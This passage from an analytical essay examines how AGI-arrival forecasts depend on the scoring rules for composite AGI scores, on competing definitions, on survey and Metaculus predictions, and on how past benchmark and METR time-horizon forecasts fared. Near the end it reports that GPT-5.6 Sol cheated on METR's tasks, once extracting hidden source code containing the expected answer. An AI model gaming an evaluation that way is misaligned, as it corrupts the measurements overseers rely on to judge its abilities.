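| 2 | Quadratic mean | 38 | 65 | September 2028 |
| 1 | Average | 27 | 57 | January 2029 |
| 0.5 | | 15 | 49 | March 2029 |
| 0.25 | | 5 | 39 | December 2029 |
| 0.1 | | 0.2 | 20 | February 2035 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 0 | 0 | no date |
| Minus infinity | Minimum | 0 | 0 | no date |

Lowering the exponent from 1 to 0.5 makes the averaging rule stricter but delays the projected date by only about ten weeks. GPT-5's score falls by eight points, which leaves more distance to cover. GPT-4's score falls by 12, so the gain between the models grows from 30 points to 34, and the steeper line offsets most of the extra distance.

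GPT-4 loses more because it scored zero in four components and GPT-5 in only one. When some components are at zero, M(p) equals the generalised mean of the others multiplied by a penalty, which is the share of non-zero components raised to the power 1/p. At p = 0.5, the penalty is 0.6² = 0.36 for GPT-4 and 0.9² = 0.81 for GPT-5. At p = 0.1, it is 0.006 and 0.35. When p is close to zero, the result depends mostly on how many components are at zero, and GPT-5's scores in the other nine hardly matter.

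At p = 0, the penalty reduces the scores of both GPT-4 and GPT-5 to zero. The formula for the line then divides 100 missing points by a gain of zero, so it gives no date. This doesn't mean that AGI will never arrive or that GPT-5 is no better than GPT-4. The score stays at zero until every component is above zero, so a forecaster who considers every component essential can't use it to measure progress before then.

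The OECD also describes a method that allows no offsetting. It compares two countries measure by measure and gives each country the weight of every measure on which it does better, splitting the weight when they tie. GPT-5 beats GPT-4 on seven components and ties on three, so it would score 85% to GPT-4's 15%. The method ignores the size of each difference, so it is useful for ranking models but not for projecting how long a gap will take to close.

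### Fourati's coherence score

Fares Fourati, a researcher at the Saudi university KAUST, proposed a way to avoid choosing a single exponent. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, averages the generalised mean over all exponents from −1 to 1:

coherence score = ½ ∫ M(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1.

An exponent of −1 gives the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more than the geometric mean does. Fourati rejects the minimum because it changes only when the weakest component does. He considers exponents from −1 to 1 moderate because they penalise gaps without giving every uneven system a score of zero.

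On this measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. At that rate of 17 points in 877 days, the remaining 76 points would take until May 2036, more than seven years later than the baseline extrapolation. Fourati doesn't make this extrapolation himself. Because he publishes whole percentages, rounding alone could put the date anywhere from September 2035 to January 2037. He also uses the version of the grades that gives GPT-5 58%.

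He defends the measure by arguing that abilities depend on one another. People who do well on one broad ability tend to do well on the others, and he cites research in which limits on working memory and mental speed held back reasoning. He also points to engineering, where the weakest part of a complex system often limits the whole.

The evidence from people applies only partly to machines. Abilities can rise and fall together because they share a cause, even if none of them requires the others. GPT-5's mathematical ability shows that a gap in memory storage doesn't have to hold back every other ability in a machine, though it may well hold back work that lasts for weeks.

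Fourati also supports the coherence score by noting that GPT-5's 24% is closer than its 58% average to its ARC-AGI-2 results, which ranged from about 10% to 18% depending on the version. GPT-4's coherence score of 7% is near its 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a reasoning test. This is weak evidence, because scores on a puzzle test depend on how hard its designers make it. The ARC-AGI-2 comparison also soon became outdated, since the best score later rose to 95%. A system with full marks in nine components and none in storage gets a coherence score of only about 38%, so if the newer models still had no storage, their coherence scores were far below 95%.

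No independent critique of the coherence score seems to have appeared, but simple calculations expose several problems for anyone who wants to extrapolate it.

The range of exponents changes the projected date by nearly seven years. Fourati averages over exponents from −1 to 1, but if a system scores zero on a component, its generalised mean is close to zero at almost every negative exponent, so the negative half of the range adds almost nothing. Averaging from 0 to 1 instead would give GPT-4 about 14% and GPT-5 about 46%, and a line through those scores reaches 100% in August 2029. Fourati's reasons for stopping at −1 are practical and hardly rule out stopping at 0.

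The treatment of zeros affects the coherence score much less than the geometric mean. Fourati replaces each zero with a floor of one millionth so that the formula still works for negative exponents. With this floor, his table shows a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5. It would be 31% with a floor of one thousandth, 4% with a floor of one trillionth, and zero with no floor. The coherence score would drop only to about 22% with no floor.

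A far larger problem is that the coherence score jumps when a system first scores above zero on its last empty component. Fourati simulates a future model that matches GPT-5 except for a storage score of 30%. He reports a substantial increase, and his formula gives a rise from 24% to about 55%. Most of that rise comes from the first of the ten storage points. If a grader had given GPT-5 that point, its coherence score would have been about 49%, and the line through the coherence scores would reach 100% in mid-2028 instead of 2036. The same point would move the date for the line through the AGI Scores by about two months.

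A grader could plausibly award that point, because it is unsettled whether a system's own notes count as memory. The coherence score therefore makes the projected date most sensitive to the component graders are most likely to disagree about.

The result also depends on the boundaries between components. If storage and retrieval formed a single memory component with twice the usual weight, GPT-5 would earn four of that component's 20 points, and no component would score zero. The ordinary average would stay the same, but the coherence score would roughly double to 50%. When Fourati also applies the stricter rule inside components, GPT-5's reasoning score falls from 70% to 19% with a weighted geometric mean, and its hearing score falls from 60% to almost zero. He concludes that even the 24% coherence score is an upper bound. A forecaster could equally conclude that a rule this sensitive to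 boundaries needs a much better reason for drawing them where they are.

Fourati acknowledges that no single number can capture general intelligence, and that any total depends on which tests are included. Gemini 3 Pro gets 67% when he applies the formula to 17 benchmarks that Google published with the model, none of which tests long-term storage. He adds that a system with a bottleneck in an essential faculty can't be said to have achieved a given fraction of AGI. The extrapolation treats the score as such a fraction, so his measure is better suited to revealing a gap than to predicting when it will close.

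### Measuring how much each choice matters

The OECD accepts composite indicators even though no set of weights is objectively correct, but it asks their makers to be open about their choices and to test how much the results depend on them. Its example is an index of technological achievement for 23 countries. With equal weights in every case, South Korea ranks fifth by weighted sum, ninth by pairwise comparison and sixteenth by geometric mean.

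One simple test is to leave out each component in turn. For the AGI Score, the line's date then ranges from March 2028 without storage to November 2029 without mathematics. Leaving out either general knowledge or vision keeps the date in January 2029.

However, testing one choice at a time misses how the choices interact. Extra weight on storage delays the date by a year under the ordinary average, but the geometric mean gives no date with or without it. The handbook therefore recommends an uncertainty analysis that varies all the choices together. A computer randomly picks a set of weights, an averaging rule and a measure to leave out, recalculates the result, and repeats the process. The spread of results shows how uncertain the index is.

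A sensitivity analysis then divides that spread among the choices. For a choice X and a result Y, the basic index is

S = V(E(Y | X)) / V(Y).

Here V is the variance, a measure of spread, and E(Y | X) is the average result when X is fixed and everything else varies. If the averaging rule had an index of 0.6, fixing the rule should remove about 60% of the variance. The rest comes from the other choices and interactions between them.

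This is hard to apply to arrival dates when a rule gives no date, because results that include "never" have no meaningful average or variance. Dropping those runs would make the dates look more certain than they are. One solution is to analyse the points gained as a fraction of the points still missing, and convert this to a date only at the end. The fraction is 0.70 for the baseline, 1.90 for weights favouring knowledge and reasoning, 0.42 for weights favouring storage, and zero for the geometric mean.

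The random draws also depend on judgement, because someone has to decide which weights and rules to include and how often to draw each one. In the handbook's example, 20 experts supplied weights. An analysis of the AGI Score would need a similar panel, preferably one that chose its weights before seeing the resulting dates.

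## What reaching 100% would mean

Whichever weights and averaging rule a forecaster uses, the projected date is only for when a set of grades reaches 100%. Most people who ask when AGI will arrive mean something larger. They may mean a system that is generally intelligent in the wider sense that it could learn whatever a person could, or the point at which AI can replace most human workers. The baseline line's date of January 2029 is at best an estimate for the grades, and the other two events could come at quite different times.

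An AGI Score of 100% wouldn't settle whether AI had met other definitions of AGI. METR's *AGI*, a short guide from a research organisation that tests AI systems, lists several. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Other definitions require an AI that generates $100 billion in profit, or one that makes the world economy grow by 10% a year. METR uses the term for AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including complicated projects that take months.

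### What a full score leaves out

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish their definition of AGI from economic ones, and say the AGI Score doesn't directly predict automation. They point out that a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent. They use the term "Replacement AI" for AI that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, making human labour economically obsolete.

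Reaching 100% is neither necessary nor sufficient for AI to take over a given job. The standard is one highly proficient, well-educated adult, tested in English, rather than the combined knowledge of every profession. A system can earn both science points with top marks on school-level exams and still lack a pharmacist's training. The tests also leave out motor skills and touch, which plumbers and nurses need. On the other hand, keeping a beat and drawing circles with a mouse are each worth a point, but a firm that replaces its translators with software needs neither. AI could therefore take over a lot of office work at a score of 80% and still leave most manual work untouched at 100%.

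The score also doesn't account for cost, although Replacement AI has to be cheaper than people. ARC Prize spent $26,098 on GPT-6 Astra's best run through ARC-AGI-3 with its Standard setup. It paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses, so the same money would have paid for about 2,000 human attempts.

Automating AI research could change the pace of everything else. Hendrycks and colleagues define "Recursive AI" as AI that can carry out the whole process of AI research and development without human input and produce markedly more advanced systems. They treat it as a separate milestone that may come before or after AGI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives reasons to expect AI research to be among the first kinds of work to be automated. It is mostly digital and has clear measures of success, and AI companies have a competitive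 motive to automate it and unmatched data on their own research process. The paper cites tentative extrapolations in which AI can do months-long research projects by mid-2028, shortly before the baseline line ends. It also notes that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

Companies have already handed much of the execution to AI. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic reports that its Claude models write more than 90% of the code it merges, and OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of AI agent labour for every human workday. This is not Recursive AI, because a system that writes the code while people decide what to build still depends on human input. But little of this work requires rhythm, musical judgement or a natural speaking voice, so AI could plausibly take over all of it without a full AGI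 Score.

Whether Recursive AI arrives before or after the score reaches 100% matters for the extrapolation. If it arrived when the best score was 85%, the last 15 points might come much faster than the trend line implies, since Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to enable rapid gains. If it arrived after 100%, it would not affect the date.

### How far the finish line moves a forecast

Two forecasts of "AGI" usually differ in both the definition used and the people who made them. AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers comes closest to isolating the effect of the definition, because in the same year, people from the same pool answer questions about two different endpoints.

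*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 about two milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" means that unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor", as AI Impacts defines it, means that for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. The researchers' combined answers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116.

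The definition of full automation covers only whether machines "could be built", so those 69 years are not the time that businesses would need to adopt the technology. The wording for the first question, in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, likewise includes the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, nevertheless treats the 69 years as adoption time when it describes full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

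If the definitions are taken literally, full automation can't come later than high-level machine intelligence, because machines that can do every task can do every occupation made up of those tasks. The gap therefore shows how differently researchers respond to two descriptions of nearly the same event. It has narrowed since the 2022 survey but is still very large.

| Survey conducted | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
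|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

AI Impacts published the last of these rounds only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on it, says that the researchers behind the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though the definitions and the form of the questions may contribute. The response rate was 10%, and the researchers analysed 1,580 responses. They think the sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies. The answers predate GPT-5, so they can't reflect events in the second half of the baseline line.

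Even for a single milestone, the forecast date depends partly on how analysts process the survey answers. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts have to fit a curve to each set and then combine the curves, and both steps involve judgement. AI Impacts' *FAQ* adds that apparently unimportant changes in how a question is asked can shift the answers. A difference of a few years between two of these dates may therefore mean very little.

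The forecasting site Metaculus has predictions for two versions of AGI with more concrete criteria. In July 2026 its members expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The second question has additional requirements, including the physical task of assembling a model car. The two predictions are about four years apart, even though they come from the same site and largely the same kind of forecaster.

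The table lists these dates alongside two others. One is from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers a panel surveyed in April and May 2026. The other is from the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which reviews an earlier round of public forecasts.

| Finish line | Who forecast it | Median date |
|---|---|---|
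| Weakly general AI: one system passes a Turing test (passing for human in conversation), resolves ambiguous pronouns, does well in school mathematics and learns an old video game | Metaculus | August 2028 |
| AI better than humans at every cognitive task | AI Futures Project's forecasters | 2030 |
| First general AI system: a longer Turing test, broad tests of knowledge and programming, and assembling a model car | Metaculus | October 2032 |
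| Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2042 |
| AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Forecasting Research Institute's experts | 2050 |
| Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2098 |

The AI Futures Project also calls its endpoint "high-level machine intelligence", but its definition leaves out physical tasks and cost. That may partly explain why its date is 12 years earlier than the researchers' date of 2042. The rest of the gap may be due to who made the forecasts, since an open forecasting exercise about AI probably attracts people who expect high-level machine intelligence soon.

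The Forecasting Research Institute's date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and the panel's median estimate of that chance was 80%. Someone who held both beliefs would give AGI only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, so their even-odds date would be after 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave 2047 on the same assumption. However, the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says that its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks, which is a reason to suspect that 2050 is too late.

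Each of these milestones differs from a 100% AGI Score. The weaker Metaculus question requires less than a full score in most respects, while the institute's definition requires professional expertise that the score doesn't test. A forecaster who cites one of these dates for or against January 2029 is therefore comparing different events.

### Full marks on a test named after AGI

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of games that the leading models could not beat six months earlier. ARC Prize ran the test with two kinds of software around the model. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. It scored 62.7% with the Standard setup, which is the same for every developer's models.

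TNW reports that OpenAI declared the AGI era based on the higher figure. OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calling Astra the best model the foundation had ever tested. But ARC Prize also wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop said evidence for that was lacking.

Whether a model has reached 100% depends partly on which setup's score is counted. For Astra, the setup mattered more than reasoning effort. It scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort on the Standard setup. TNW adds that software built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. ARC Prize now publishes results from both of its setups and considers both legitimate, because one compares models on equal terms and the other measures a model with the features its developer designed for it.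 If someone had forecast a full score by the end of 2026 without naming a setup, they could claim to have been right, while a critic could claim the forecast was 37 points out.

The higher figure wouldn't have proved AGI even if everyone had accepted it. ARC Prize said when it released the test that saturating the test would not be proof of AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games sample a small part of that ability, with fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says they lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. It believes that a future AGI should be able to solve them on the Standard setup. On that view, passing the test is necessary for AGI but not sufficient.

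Another reason for doubt was that, according to TNW, Astra did worse than the model it replaced on banking support, scientific Python and long-context reasoning in Artificial Analysis's own tests at launch.

ARC Prize had also expected people to keep needing fewer moves than AI to solve an unfamiliar game. On the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. Test designers can be wrong about which human advantage will last, and they find out only when a system passes.

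A full AGI Score would be much stronger evidence than a full score on ARC-AGI-3, whose kind of puzzle corresponds to about one of the AGI Score's 100 points. It would mean that one system could remember, see, hear, calculate and reason at a high human level. Hendrycks and colleagues also state in advance that 100% signifies AGI, a commitment ARC Prize did not make. Still, defining AGI this way doesn't guarantee that the list of abilities is complete. Once a system had earned every point, people would look for things it couldn't do, and they might find some that matter.

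### The case for a narrow target

A forecaster could accept all this and still prefer the AGI Score, because a forecast needs an event that somebody can check. An October 2026 poll by the news site Cybernews, covered in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, used a verbal definition instead of a score. Cybernews asked 103 researchers about a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. This is close to Hendrycks and colleagues' one-sentence definition. Of the respondents, 22.3% said such a system already existed, 24.3% expected one within two years and 3.9% thought it impossible.

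These people had access to the same models in the same fortnight. If they can't agree on whether AGI has arrived, they won't agree later on whose forecast was right. A list of tasks makes the disagreement more useful, because someone who says AGI already exists then has to name a system that can retell a story after 48 hours' worth of other experience, or explain why that task shouldn't count.

The argument works for the AGI Score itself, but the score is harder to check than Metaculus questions because two competent graders could disagree on whether a system had reached 100%. Forecasters can avoid much of this problem by agreeing on a grader and a set of rules beforehand.

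It works less well for the other two events, because a precise forecast of the score doesn't make forecasts of those events precise. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a system gets a full score by 2030, and a 40% chance that such a system could do most office work. The chance that both happen by 2030 is then 20%. AI that can do most office work by then is more likely than that, because it might arrive without a full score, but the forecaster has to estimate that chance separately. The line through 27% and 57% doesn't provide that estimate or the 40%.

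It is therefore better to forecast a narrow target, provided that the forecaster doesn't rename it afterwards. A forecast of "a 50% chance of a full AGI Score by 2030" can be checked and found wrong. Changing it to "a 50% chance of AGI by 2030" on the same evidence may lead readers to plan for losing their jobs, based on a test that was never meant to predict job losses.

### 95% or 100%

Hendrycks and colleagues set the bar for AGI at 100%, while Khoja forecasts when a score will exceed 95%. The last five points take under five months on the baseline straight line, but going from 95% to 99.5% takes more than four years on the logit curve. The choice of threshold therefore matters little unless progress slows near the top.

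The best reason to prefer 95% is that a demand for perfection gives small grading errors too much power. Suppose a system truly meets the standard on all 47 narrower abilities, but a grader has a 1% chance of wrongly failing it on each, independently of the rest. The chance of a full score is then

0.99^47 ≈ 62%.

With a 2% chance of error, it falls to 39%. Under Khoja's threshold, the same system would pass more than nine times in ten at the 1% error rate, because a single mistake rarely lowers the score by more than four points.

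A full score may also require more than the informal definition does, because it represents mastery of every tested ability. Many well-educated adults have forgotten their calculus or can't tell which of two notes is higher, and nobody would say they lack general intelligence.

A score of 95% doesn't specify which points are missing. Rhythm, musical judgement and skill with a mouse are worth three points together, and few people would mind if a system lacked them. Avoiding hallucinations is worth four points, so a system could score 96% and still confidently state falsehoods often enough to earn none of those four. It could also score 96% with no ability to transcribe speech, or with none of the four points for induction.

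A minimum score for each component would remove most of this problem. If a system needed more than 95% in total and at least eight points out of ten in every component, it could still miss rhythm and musical judgement, but it couldn't fail completely on any ability worth three points or more. This threshold is better for forecasting than 95% alone or a perfect score. It still differs from the definition of AGI that Hendrycks and colleagues give, so a forecaster who uses it should present the date as when a system will reach that threshold, not when AGI will arrive.

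## How forecasts of test scores have fared

Nobody can check a forecast of the AGI Score yet, but forecasters have predicted other AI test scores for years, and the target dates of many of those forecasts have passed. Such a forecast can go wrong because the curve has the wrong shape, because the inputs change (through a new training method, for example), or because the test behaves differently from what the forecaster assumed.

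### A record on the last day

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform where professional forecasters win money for accuracy. The forecasters predicted the best AI score on each of four tests as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the tests were MATH and MMLU. The other two involved recognising images altered to fool computers and recognising actions in short videos.

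The best score on MATH was then 6.9%. The forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the best system scored about 68%. They had given scores that high a very low probability on both tests. They also underestimated progress on the videos, though by less, and overestimated progress on the altered images.

Google published the 50.3% score on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so if the question had closed a day earlier, the same forecast would have been almost six points too high. The new score came from Minerva, a language model that Google had trained further on mathematical text, and no one could have predicted the jump by fitting a curve to earlier scores. The forecasters had not expected a score above 50% on MATH until around 2025.

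Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty a forecaster could express, which explains part of the forecasters' error. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, to predict the 2026 score using software without that limit. Samotsvety gave roughly a 75% chance that the MATH record would still be below 50.3% in 2026.

The next round of forecasts was much more accurate. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result at the 66th. Metaculus users did about as well, while Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again. By then forecasters knew about Minerva, and Steinhardt had written down where he expected further gains to come from. He got most of the sources right, but forgot that larger models would also train on more data.

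Other people's forecasts for the same tests were less accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found in a 2025 paper that both AI experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuaLITY, a reading test.

### Averages are easier than single tasks

Steinhardt's forecasters used judgement. Another approach is to fit a curve relating a model's score to the computing power used to train it. David Owen tested this approach in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), using BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied language tasks. He fitted curves to the scores of smaller models and used them to predict the scores of models trained with ten times as much computing power. The predictions were off by about 6 percentage points for the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a difficult subset, and by about 18 for individual tasks.

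Average scores are easier to predict than scores on single tasks because a task that improves sooner than expected can offset one that improves later. If the errors on single tasks were independent, averaging the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard would shrink an 18-point error to about 4 points. The actual error was 6 points, which suggests that the errors partly share a cause, and averaging can't remove that shared part. The AGI Score averages only ten components, so it should be easier to predict than any one component but harder than the BIG-Bench Hard average.

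Owen's method requires a figure for how much computing went into a model, which companies now seldom publish. It also treats models with different training recipes alike. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) addresses the second problem. A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to its size, data or computing power. Researchers usually find one by training a series of models themselves, but Ruan and his colleagues used models that other people had already released.

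One study applied principal component analysis to a table of models and their benchmark scores. This technique finds the weighted combination of scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. This combination accounted for about 80% of the variation, so a single number summarises most of the differences between models' scores. Within a family of models that share a training recipe, this number rises steadily with the logarithm of training compute. Forecasters can then use an S-curve to convert it into a score on a chosen test.

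A forecaster who wants to predict next year's best model still has a problem, because that model may belong to a family that doesn't exist yet. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, point out that extending an existing family would miss improvements in later recipes and come out too low. They replaced computing power with the release date, which everybody knows, and forecast in two steps:

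capability = c × date + d

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(k × capability + m))).

The first step fits a straight line to the best models so far. The second fits the S-curve again, to all the models. Two measures of capability were tried, the first principal component and a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers and choose the better one. Elo ratings have no maximum, so the straight line can keep rising.

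The test sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, fitted the formulas to the earlier groups, and predicted the scores of the best models in the next group. It covered six benchmarks and six routes from input to score. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points.

| Route to the score | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
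| Directly | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Forecasts based on release date had smaller errors when they used a capability measure as an intermediate step. These figures probably understate the method's error, because some of the test periods lasted only two months. Pimpale and colleagues say they have little evidence of how the method performs over longer periods.

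### Three predictions for January 2026

They also used release dates and Elo ratings to forecast January 2026 scores on three tests of AI agents, about eleven months ahead, and anyone can now check these predictions. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent must fix real software bugs, and Cybench uses tasks from professional hacking competitions. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine learning problems, and a score of 1 matches the human experts' baseline.

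The website AI Digest had just asked people to forecast scores on the same three tests and two others. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts with the best results at the end of 2025.

| Test | Pimpale and colleagues | Survey median | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
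| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | none | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | none | 40% | 40.7% |

For the first two tests, the table gives Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts for agents with the best publicly known supporting software. Their forecasts for agents with very simple software were lower, at 54% and 55%. The record scores can't be used to check these, because none of the records was set under the same restrictions.

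The forecasts from the curve and the crowd were both six or seven points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 to 20 points too low on Cybench. Since the two methods had little in common, the tests are a likely source of the error.

The S-curve for SWE-bench Verified is based on the assumption that a perfect agent would score 100%. Epoch AI found that 87% of the problems could be solved by at least one of the many models it had run. To meet the forecast, a single model would have needed to solve as many problems as all of those models combined. Some of the problems are also faulty, although Epoch AI doubts that this held scores down to 80%.

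Forecasts for Cybench may have been too low because developers hadn't tried very hard on it yet. Better supporting software added 33 points to Pimpale and colleagues' forecast for SWE-bench Verified but only 11 to their Cybench forecast, which they attributed to a lack of effort on Cybench so far. A curve fitted to scores from a neglected test will be too low once developers start working on it. Many survey respondents gave low forecasts for a different reason, which was that they thought AI companies would hesitate to publish high scores on a hacking test.

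On RE-Bench, the curve did much worse than the crowd because of its inputs. Pimpale and colleagues fitted their formulas almost entirely to models that predated reasoning models, and they warned that this could make the forecasts too low. Their central estimate was that agents would match the expert baseline in December 2026, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already exceeded it by the end of 2025, although on only five of the seven problems. That result fell within their 95% range for the date, but the range excluded very little, since it ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

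### Fifteen problems

In a more recent example on a much smaller test, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel to forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems. The survey ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, almost five years earlier than forecast.

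A reader commented below the institute's article that this section had only 15 problems. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had solved one problem each, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, including two that none of those four models had solved. The institute's headline comparison of 14% with 33% is therefore a comparison of two solved problems with five.

Luck matters a great deal with so few problems. A model with a true success rate of 14% has about a 5% chance of solving five or more out of 15. But the institute asked for the best score by any model. If ten such models took the test and their luck was independent, the chance that at least one solved five or more would be about 39%. GPT-5.2 was very likely better at programming than earlier models, but a forecaster who predicts record scores on a small test should raise the prediction to allow for the luckiest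 model. The same applies to forecasts of when "a model" will first reach a given score, since only the highest result counts.

### METR's time horizon

METR avoids a percentage altogether. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. METR gives an AI agent a large set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits an S-curve to its successes and failures:

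P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))).

Here t is the time a person needs, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The agent succeeds half the time when t equals h, so h is its 50% time horizon. Setting the success probability P to 80% gives a task length of h × e^(−1.39/β).

At its release, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, which makes β about 0.8. The same curve would put its 99% horizon at roughly half a minute. METR doesn't report that figure, because measuring it properly would take many more very short tasks. The horizon doesn't measure how long an agent can work by itself. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

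Like the Epoch Capabilities Index, the horizon has no upper limit. In its original paper, from March 2025, METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Todd extended that trend and got a horizon of several weeks, at 50% reliability, by late 2028.

Progress soon exceeded the seven-month trend. METR (2026) put the increase over the nine months after the paper at about sixfold, whereas doubling every seven months would give a factor of 2.4. An exponential curve was still reasonable, but its rate was too low because it averaged slow early years with a faster recent period.

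In January 2026, METR (2026) released new estimates based on 228 tasks, up from 170. They offer a fairer test because one table contains slow, medium and fast rates, depending on where the trend starts. The best model in that table was Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 320 minutes. The next table extends each rate from that model's release in November 2025 to the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

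| Trend fitted to models since | Doubling time | Projected horizon in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 14 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 24 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 49 hours |

METR published its next large update on 20 November 2026. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. If a working week means 40 hours, the projection from the fastest rate was the closest, though slightly too high, while the projection from the longest trend was too low by a factor of almost three. At the newly reported pace, models would be able to complete two-week tasks around the end of 2026, nearly two years earlier than Todd extrapolated.

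This success for the fast rate deserves some caution, because METR had changed its tasks again in between, and the choice of tasks affects the trend. The January revision lowered the original GPT-4's horizon from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 and raised GPT-5's from 138 to 214, although neither model had changed. In a trend drawn through only these two models, which are the ones used for the baseline, the horizon doubles every 188 days with the old tasks and every 148 days with the new ones. It reaches one working month (167 hours) in October 2028 with the old tasks and in November 2027 with the new ones.

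Long horizons are also hard to measure. METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the January tasks, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the 228 tasks were that long. METR had timed people on five of the 31 tasks estimated at eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Extrapolations of 6 hours and 60 hours for that model would both have been consistent with the measurement.

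GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was even harder to measure. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon was either 11.3 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated such attempts, and METR considers neither figure reliable. If horizons double every 3.6 months, that gap equals about 16 months of progress.

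METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds longer tasks and more open-ended ones, but according to its full title, these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### Forecasts that were too fast

Some forecasts were too high. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in spring 2025, predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 85% by the end of August 2025. When GPT-5 was released that month, the forum commenter tdko noted that the record was 75%. The scenario also projected an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, but GPT-5 had reached only 25 minutes. METR's best 50% horizon for a model released that year was about six hours, and the 80% horizon is usually several times shorter, so the projection was almost certainly far too high. The error came from the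 scenario's curve, which assumed that each doubling would take less time than the last. Four months after publication, the measurements were already below the curve.

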